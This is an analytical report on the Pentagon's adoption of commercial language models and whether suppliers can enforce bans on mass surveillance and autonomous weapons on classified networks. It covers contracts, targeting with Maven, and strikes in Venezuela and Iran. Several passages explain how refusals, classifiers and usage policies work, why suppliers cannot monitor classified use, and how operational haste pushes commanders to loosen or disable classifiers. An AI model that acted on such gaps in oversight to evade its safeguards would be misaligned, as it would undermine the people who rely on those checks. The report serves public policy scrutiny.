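# Can AI Companies Keep Their Safeguards on Military Use During Active Operations?

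## What the companies promised and how their models reached military networks

The United States military uses large language models, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, to digest intelligence, draft documents and support planning. It buys access to the leading models from the private companies that build them, chiefly Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Some of these companies have announced red lines, which are uses they say they will not allow for any customer. The two that come up repeatedly are mass surveillance of Americans at home and fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

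In 2026 these limits led to an open dispute. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) wanted every supplier to accept an all-lawful-uses term, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. It also moved Anthropic's work to competitors that had accepted the term.

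### From the company to the soldier

A model seldom goes straight from the company that trained it to the person who uses it. The company decides which version to supply, and then a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, or a prime contractor (a company that holds the main government contract), installs it on servers that meet the government's security rules. A prime contractor may also build another company's model into its own product. The most important prime contractor for this report is Palantir, a data-analysis company. Its Maven Smart System combines intelligence and battlefield data for military staff, and a language model is one of its many components. An officer who uses Maven is using Palantir's product and may never deal with the company that trained the model.

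In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office listed the ways its users could then access language models (CDAO, 2025). The combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations) and the Joint Staff used an Army workspace built on Ask Sage. The rest of the Pentagon used models embedded in its data platforms, including Maven.

The network the copy runs on matters a great deal. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level", as DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains. Level 5 is the highest grade for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal the Pentagon opened to all personnel in December 2025, runs at that level. Level 6 covers secret data. Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material, though Breaking Defense (2026) calls the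 Level 7 label only semi-official.

Levels 6 and 7 are classified networks, which carry secret government information, are cut off from the public internet, and are open only to people with clearance. Engineers without clearance cannot read what users type there, and a company cannot monitor or update its model over the ordinary internet, as it does with its commercial model. Models can also run beyond these networks, on devices in the field such as drones instead of in data centres. This is called edge deployment.

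Before the model leaves, its maker can attach controls to it. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which came out of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describe three layers around the commercial version of Claude:

- Training shapes how the model behaves, and one result is refusals, a trained tendency to decline certain requests.
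- Separate safeguards watch for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in. Much of this work falls to classifiers, programs that score prompts or answers for signs of forbidden use and may flag or block them.
- A usage policy, the written rules that a customer accepts, forbids certain applications. It is a promise and has no technical force of its own.

Only some of this protection exists on Claude Gov, Anthropic's family of models for national security customers. The usage policy for Pentagon work also applied indirectly, through the agreement of the partners hosting the model. OpenAI says that in its own Pentagon agreement it kept full control of its "safety stack", the company's name for the refusals, classifiers and other technical controls it runs around a model.

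### The agreements of July 2025 and May 2026

Anthropic reached classified networks first. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners in March 2025. The company also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to DefenseScoop, Claude, available through Palantir, was for a time the only model from the Pentagon's main AI suppliers used in classified work. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told the outlet that this had "paved the way" for the others.

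On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Officially the money was for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. The public learned little more until a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced over 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents, the basis of The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

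These prototype agreements covered much more than a software licence. The companies agreed to build tools for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", brief officials on what their models could do and where the technology was heading, join the military in tabletop exercises, and forecast the risks of their own products. In return they could receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats. One stated aim was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that this closeness "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. That conclusion seems too quick, since a company can work closely with a customer and still hold it to a rule. But the closeness does mean that all four companies had reason to expect their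 models to be used in war.

Follow-up deals covered the classified work. xAI reached one in February 2026, and OpenAI reached one on 27 February. OpenAI's amended contract lets it place its engineers with combatant commands and has a section headed "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their classified-network contracts.

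On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Signing an agreement did not mean that a company's systems were already running on those networks. Breaking Defense reported that all eight companies were approved for them, while DefenseScoop could not establish whether every company yet had authorisation. DefenseScoop's account fits the press release better, which says only that the companies "will provide resources" to deploy.

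Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, grouped the eight companies into makers of proprietary models, open-source suppliers and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about them beyond the word "lawful".

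Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok instead.

### The companies' public limits

From the start, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon included its two red lines, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was otherwise fairly permissive, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the bans to Michael by saying that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that surveillance law predated what AI can do with data about Americans.

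OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses outright until 2024. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) replaces that ban with three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company also restricts the deployment to the cloud, which rules out edge devices, but it accepted "all lawful purposes" as the contract's general rule.

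Google had its own ban on using AI for surveillance and for technologies meant mainly to injure people, but reversed it in 2025. The Pentagon's May announcement mentions no limit on the use of Google's and xAI's models except that it be lawful, and neither company answered The Intercept's questions about its contract. Oracle (2026) also described its deployment as "for lawful use", and the Pentagon described those of NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon in the same terms.

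Lawfulness is a weaker limit than it may sound. Warren noted that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Companies can also rewrite their own public rules, as the abandoned bans show. OpenAI went from forbidding military use to offering engineers to combatant commands in about two years.

### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- 2024: OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, and US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude.
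- 2025: Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance.
- March 2025: The Pentagon began using Claude Gov.
- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announced the four prototype agreements.
- Autumn 2025: The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept the all-lawful-uses term.
- December 2025: The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth ordered the term into all Pentagon contracts for AI services.
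- 23 February 2026: Axios reported xAI's deal for classified systems.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its classified agreement.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- March 2026: The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude in the bombardment of Iran.
- 9 March 2026: Anthropic sued in two federal courts, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.
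- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announced the eight classified-network agreements.
- 27 August 2026: The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 31 August 2026: ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.
- 25 September 2026: The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a separate statute.
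- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.
- 20 November 2026: That request was still pending when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

### Three questions in one dispute

People on both sides tend to argue about three things at once. One is who should set the limits, which is a question of democratic authority that engineering can't settle. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Amodei agreed in public that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he insisted on a narrow set of exceptions. Warren wants Congress to see the terms and have a say.

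OpenAI's public red line rules out directing autonomous weapons, but the clause it published applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Whether the limits are well worded is a legal question, separate from whether companies have the right to set them, so someone who supports that right could still find the clause too weak.

The third question is whether anyone can detect a forbidden use and stop it once the model is running on a classified network. What follows focuses on this question because, without enforcement, the answers to the other two have little practical effect. When Hegseth talks of a veto, he assumes that enforcement is possible, since a written promise works as a veto only if the supplier can find out that a unit has broken it and then act. The Pentagon's original case against Anthropic relied on the claim that the company kept backdoor access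 to its deployed models, but the government later backed away from that claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no such access, cannot enforce its Pentagon usage policy by technical means, and has no direct view of how the military uses Claude.

OpenAI says its arrangement is different because it runs its own classifiers in the cloud and has cleared staff involved, so it can check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

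## How fast adoption and active operations affect safeguards

Hegseth's order to put the all-lawful-uses term into AI contracts is one sentence in a six-page memorandum, and most of the other pages are about speed. He signed the memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), on 9 January 2026. It is addressed to the department's senior leaders and combatant commanders, and its stated goal is an "AI-first" military.

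### The January memorandum

Several of the orders carry deadlines:

- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.
- The under secretary for acquisition must put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which meant by 8 July 2026.
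- Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" must give a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it).
- Any office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" that could slow adoption, including security authorisations, contracting rules, and "test and evaluation and certification". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, such as the Pentagon's internal rules. Hegseth separately told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

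Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which does away with the supplier's written rules. He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how reliably a model does what people intend, though Hegseth does not define the word. His statement gives officials a reason to field a model even when they are unsure how it will behave.

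The CDAO is to track deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and Hegseth wanted future funding to depend mainly on those numbers. Exercises that leave AI out face a budget review. The memorandum calls for a benchmark of "model objectivity", aimed at ideological tuning, but it contains no measure of targeting mistakes or civilian harm.

### How many people use the tools

Michael said that the Pentagon had only 80,000 AI users when it opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 and 1.5 million people on the portal by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Most of the growth came early. Almost two months after the launch, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the portal had had 1.1 million unique users and that five of the six military branches had adopted it in place of older systems. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026)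 reported 1.3 million users in May, and Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of 3 million.

These figures may overstate how deep the change is, since a count of users can include people who tried the portal once. CDO Magazine also reports a total of 57 million prompts by May, which is about 44 per user in five months, or roughly two a week. Much of the work is routine office work such as contract paperwork. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* points out that the Pentagon has released no error rates or accuracy figures, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the models do this work.

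Maven has far fewer users, but a mistake in their work can kill someone. It grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

### What Maven does, and what a language model adds

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to help analysts review drone video. Google worked on it first and left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the current system works.

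Maven first pulls many kinds of data onto one map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision programs then draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite pictures or drone video. An operator picks a target, and the software uses distance, fuel and time to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The operator orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people.

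The language model runs on top of this, in a layer of Palantir software. Staff can use it to ask questions in plain English, search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and develop possible courses of action. Opinions differ on how much that matters. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before language models existed. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it adds that Claude helps Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets. But an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision.

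Both accounts can be right. An officer who works from a model's summary of the intelligence may choose differently because of what the summary leaves out, even if the model never proposes a target.

### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to a Guardian report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story reprinted by To Vima, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir.

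The sourcing is thin. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the Guardian and others repeated its account. Reuters could not immediately verify it. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic would not discuss any specific operation. Nobody has published what Claude did. Its role could have ranged from summarising documents to something much closer to the fighting.

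It is also unclear whether the reported use broke a rule. Anthropic's general usage policy forbids using Claude to facilitate violence, but the Pentagon worked under its own, looser policy. The raid came six days before Hegseth signed his memorandum. If the Journal is right, Claude was already being used in combat operations by then, and an Anthropic executive's question about the raid later became part of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

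### Iran, from February 2026

The evidence is much better for the war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior officials, Maven had helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

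Claude's role is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The reported use came hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

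Michael has said that the Pentagon was "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI, and CSIS identifies Anthropic as the company behind Maven's language features at the time. It is therefore reasonable to treat Claude's presence in Maven as established, but nobody has published a record that ties Claude to a particular strike.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports gave a death toll of at least 175. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a later figure of 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

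A military investigation has preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March. The school building had once been part of an adjacent Iranian base, which US forces were attacking. Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were taken down, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. These changes were visible in public satellite images, but the agency's data still labelled the building as military.

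CNN later reported that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a CNN story carried by KEYT, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command then held on to it. The Pentagon had still not released the findings in late November.

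No public evidence shows whether Maven proposed the school as a target in this strike, or whether Claude processed anything about it. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked whether AI had a role, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and old data, while other press reports cited by O'Connor list over-reliance on AI among the causes. Both explanations could be true, because Maven could have passed on the agency's wrong label to officers who trusted what it showed them.

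Defense One concluded that targeting had outpaced the ability to check. The timing gives some reason to doubt this inference. The United States chose the day the war began, so planners could have checked fixed targets for the first morning well in advance. The label had also been wrong for about ten years. Either haste or ordinary neglect might explain why nobody caught the error on a list of a thousand targets.

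Neither of Anthropic's red lines would have prevented the missile strike on the school, even with perfect enforcement. Military officers created the coordinates, so the attack fell outside the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, and it did not involve domestic surveillance. A limit to lawful uses did not prevent it either, even though the law already covered the mistake. The laws of war require all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take them.

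### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that other countries are adopting military AI too, and that models improve so quickly that a force using last year's version may face an enemy with something better. He believes the United States has the best AI companies, the most investment and two decades of combat data, but that these count for little if developers and soldiers cannot use them. Annett and Giordano note that Michael has argued the Pentagon used too little AI in the past. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said when the military AI strategy came out, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

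The older way of working had serious drawbacks. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes recorded around the clock and nobody watched the footage. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cooper has said that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. If analysts find a missile launcher a day late, it may already have fired on an American base, so delay can kill people, just as a hasty mistake can.

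Minab can even support the case for more automation. The fatal error there was an outdated label, and a program that compared new satellite images with old ones might have flagged the fence years before the war. On this view, the danger came from updating the data slowly by hand, and more automation would have made the children safer.

This is a good argument, but it supports tools that check targets as much as tools that find them. None of the memorandum's seven projects has checking targets as its stated purpose. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so do not get them. Lewis also warned that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can repeat old errors faster.

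Faster strikes have not ended the war either. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, but the fighting was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Fast targeting may still protect troops, even if it doesn't win the war.

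### How haste weakens a safeguard

Fast adoption can weaken a safeguard without anyone breaking a promise, for example when a model is installed before the parties argue about its terms. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, eight months before the Pentagon made its own agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's usage policy applied from the start, but the Pentagon didn't ask the company to drop its limits until autumn 2025. Military staff had been using Claude for months by then, so a dispute over wording also threatened a working system.

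Hegseth's remedy is to make suppliers replaceable. The memorandum requires modular software, so that the Pentagon can replace parts without the prime contractor's help. That would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company and take away much of a company's leverage when it threatens to leave.

The 30-day target leaves little time for testing, because the Pentagon must also approve a new model's security and connect it to other software within that period. Safeguards do not automatically carry over from the previous version. A newly trained model may decline different requests, and a classifier tuned to the old model's answers may miss problems in the new model's answers. Each release therefore needs new tests on military tasks, but an official who asks for more time to run them is requesting something Hegseth has listed as a blocker.

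In practice, the Pentagon has sometimes moved much more slowly. In February the Journal described ChatGPT as having recently joined GenAI.mil, but military staff did not get access to it there until 31 August. The dates alone don't show how much of that time was spent on testing.

Deadlines also affect the contracts. OpenAI reached its classified agreement the day before the bombing of Iran began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed", and the company later amended it. Companies can therefore fix terms after signing, if the customer agrees. Rushed negotiations favor the Pentagon because it already has standard wording, while the company has to draft every exception. After the January memorandum, contracting officials who gave a supplier more time to negotiate also risked missing Hegseth's 180-day deadline.

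Human review suffers when the number of targets grows faster than the number of people checking them. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, which gives an idea of the workload but not the time each target got, since many people work in parallel and prepare some targets beforehand. Before a strike, intelligence staff build a database of targets and a list of places that forces must not hit, specialists match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander. Each stage is a chance to notice a mistake, and Maven shortens at least some of these stages. Feldstein called the time that operators have to review a target "exceedingly small". Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

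CSIS takes the opposite view, that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Cukor's figures give that some support, because software that gathers the data could leave people more time to think. The effect depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Judging by the numbers from Iran, they appear to have used a good deal of it to strike more targets.

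A company could fully enforce its red line on autonomous weapons even if officers came to exercise almost no judgement over each strike. If an officer approves a target after looking at a screen for a few seconds, the weapon is not fully autonomous under the usual definition, because a human still made the approval.

Finally, people become reluctant to interrupt a tool they depend on. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff who have given up those systems may have little to go back to. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed that Maven become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that commanders relied so heavily on Maven with Claude that, if Amodei told the military to stop using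 it, the administration would use government powers to keep the technology until a replacement was ready. Vincent found that some classified work still ran on Claude six months after the ban.

The same reluctance applies to much smaller interventions. An office worker loses a few minutes if a classifier wrongly blocks a request on GenAI.mil, but the same error during an air campaign may make an officer lose a target, and commanders will want the classifier loosened or switched off.

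## What the contract terms forbid and permit

A company's contract is the first thing that determines whether it can refuse a commander who wants a classifier switched off. No complete contract for a classified network is public, so outsiders rely on published excerpts, court records and leaks.

### Which texts are public

OpenAI's terms are the best documented. On 28 February 2026 the company published what it called the relevant language of its contract. After a public backlash it negotiated two more sentences with the Pentagon and published them on 2 March. The Intercept later obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February, but the government had blacked out the section on oversight. The published wording may be out of date, because OpenAI reached another agreement in May. In July Warren asked Hegseth whether that agreement used the same language as the February one.

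The main source on Anthropic's terms is the court record from the lawsuit, which includes emails in which Amodei and Michael traded draft clauses from December 2025 to March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes some of these emails in its order and briefly describes the two prohibitions in the usage policy.

Google reached its classified deal in late April. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes the reported terms to one article in The Information, which relied on an anonymous source and noted that the full details are classified. Other outlets mostly repeated the same quotations, so they add little corroboration. Google's statement in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) is close to the reported wording, which makes the leak more believable.

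No wording from xAI's contract has become public. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman reports that Altman, who runs xAI's competitor OpenAI, told his staff he assumed xAI would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." Tillipman teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, and her two articles are the closest public analysis of the OpenAI contract.

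### The surveillance clauses

Anthropic's policy prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, even if Pentagon lawyers conclude that it is legal. Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the all-lawful-uses term to keep this prohibition independent of what the law allows. The court's description gives no threshold for "mass", so the two sides could argue over whether a programme that followed 500 people would count.

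OpenAI's February clause instead begins by permitting "all lawful purposes". It then lists the rules that intelligence work must follow, including the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. After the list, it prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". U.S. persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents.

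It is hard to say what "unconstrained" rules out, because almost any official programme has some constraint, such as a time limit or a supervisor's approval. It is also unclear what counts as "private", because a data broker may sell the same records to any advertiser who pays. The sentence ends with the awkward phrase "as consistent with these authorities", which seems to mean that the listed laws determine what is allowed. Most of the clause therefore repeats limits that already bind the Pentagon.

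Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but if the contract contains the same rule, the company can treat the violation as a breach of contract.

The March sentences are stronger. They drop the word "unconstrained" and cover more than the "mass" surveillance named in the company's public red line, stating that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They also state that the Pentagon "understands" this limit to cover deliberate tracking that relies on commercially acquired personal information. Because the contract includes that understanding, it is harder for the Pentagon's lawyers to argue for a narrower one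 later.

The word "intentionally" narrows the ban on domestic surveillance. The published text does not define domestic surveillance, so, as Tillipman points out, the parties could disagree about whether the ban covers information on Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. Compliance would then depend on how a unit describes its purpose. She also questions the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", which might reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. She favours the second reading because the other published clauses also define their limits by laws that the Pentagon interprets.

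OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Neither of the two published sentences contains that promise.

Google's reported wording is weaker than either version of OpenAI's. The parties agree that the military "should not" use the system for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers normally use "shall" to create a duty, while "should" often expresses only a hope. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to surveillance. If it does, the clause would not rule out mass surveillance that a person supervises.

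According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". That seems to describe the leaked sentences fairly, though the rest of the contract could contain firmer restrictions.

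### One request under each set of terms

Suppose an analyst at a combatant command has phone location records that the Pentagon bought from a data broker. The analyst asks a model to combine the records with other purchased data to link each phone to a name, a home address and a daily routine. Many of the phones belong to people in the United States.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that the government can currently buy such data legally. He adds that using AI to analyse it in bulk, which may amount to mass surveillance, is "not currently restricted by law or prohibited by law". The example is also realistic. Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and asked Hegseth whether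 it analyses them with AI.

The answer depends on how broad the analyst's request is. A broad request might cover every resident of an American city. A narrow one might cover only the phones that were often near a suspected foreign agent, most of which would belong to Americans who had done nothing wrong.

| Terms | Everyone in a city | People near one suspected foreign agent |
|---|---|---|
| All-lawful-uses term alone | Permitted, if Jain is right about the law | Permitted |
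| xAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, as reported | Discouraged, but Google cannot veto it if it is lawful | Permitted |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Unclear | Probably permitted |
| OpenAI, with the 2 March additions | Forbidden, on the better reading | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Forbidden | Probably permitted |

Whether OpenAI's February terms permit the city-wide request depends on two things: whether purchased records count as "private information" and whether the unit can state a foreign intelligence purpose. A unit that says it is looking for foreign agents among the residents has stated such a purpose, and arguably a constraint on its search as well.

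The March additions settle most of that. The city-wide request is deliberate tracking with purchased data, which the new wording specifically mentions. A Pentagon lawyer could still reply that the limit applies only "consistent with applicable laws" and that the purchase was lawful. But if the ban excluded lawful purchases, the sentence about purchased data would forbid almost nothing, and courts usually avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect. This is the best argument against Tillipman's narrower reading, at least for bulk tracking. It does not apply to the narrow request, where the analyst can truthfully say that the Americans in the results were not the target.

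Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covers the city-wide request, since it is hard to imagine a definition of the term that leaves it out. The narrow request is probably acceptable, because the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. If the analyst repeated the narrow request for 2,000 suspects, the requests together might amount to mass surveillance, even though no single one would.

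The dispute over terms would matter less if everyone agreed that mass surveillance was already illegal. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considers it illegal and had no plans to use the company's models for it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* argues instead that the Pentagon would not have fought Anthropic's ban unless it thought some mass domestic surveillance was legal. Another possible explanation is that Hegseth objects to any limit written by a supplier, even one that doesn't hinder the military. His public statements about vetoes fit that explanation better.

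### The weapons clauses and Directive 3000.09

As the court describes it, Anthropic's second prohibition, on lethal autonomous warfare, has no qualifying words. Google's reported clause restricts autonomous weapons, "including target selection", but its closing phrase allows all of these uses under appropriate human oversight. Naming target selection makes the restriction sound broad because systems such as Maven are used in choosing targets.

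OpenAI's clause is narrower than the company's public red line, which rules out directing autonomous weapons. The contract says the model will not "independently direct" such weapons, so the ban does not cover a model that proposes a target to an officer for approval. The ban also applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it has no effect where no such rule exists. A companion clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already require a human's approval.

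The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an internal policy, signed by a deputy secretary, that the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. Under the directive, a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it.

Above all, the directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate a weapon, but it does not define "appropriate". The military must also test each system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts, and check that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended.

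Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering (Michael's post) before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The reviewers check the design, the test results and the legal review.

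There are several ways around these approvals:

- Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks do not need them, provided that they target equipment and not people.
- Semi-autonomous weapons do not need them either. Their software may find, identify and rank targets, and even time the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack.
- In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews altogether. The waiver does not remove the requirement for human judgment.
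- The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles, or to software that is not part of a weapon system.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. When the current version came out, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

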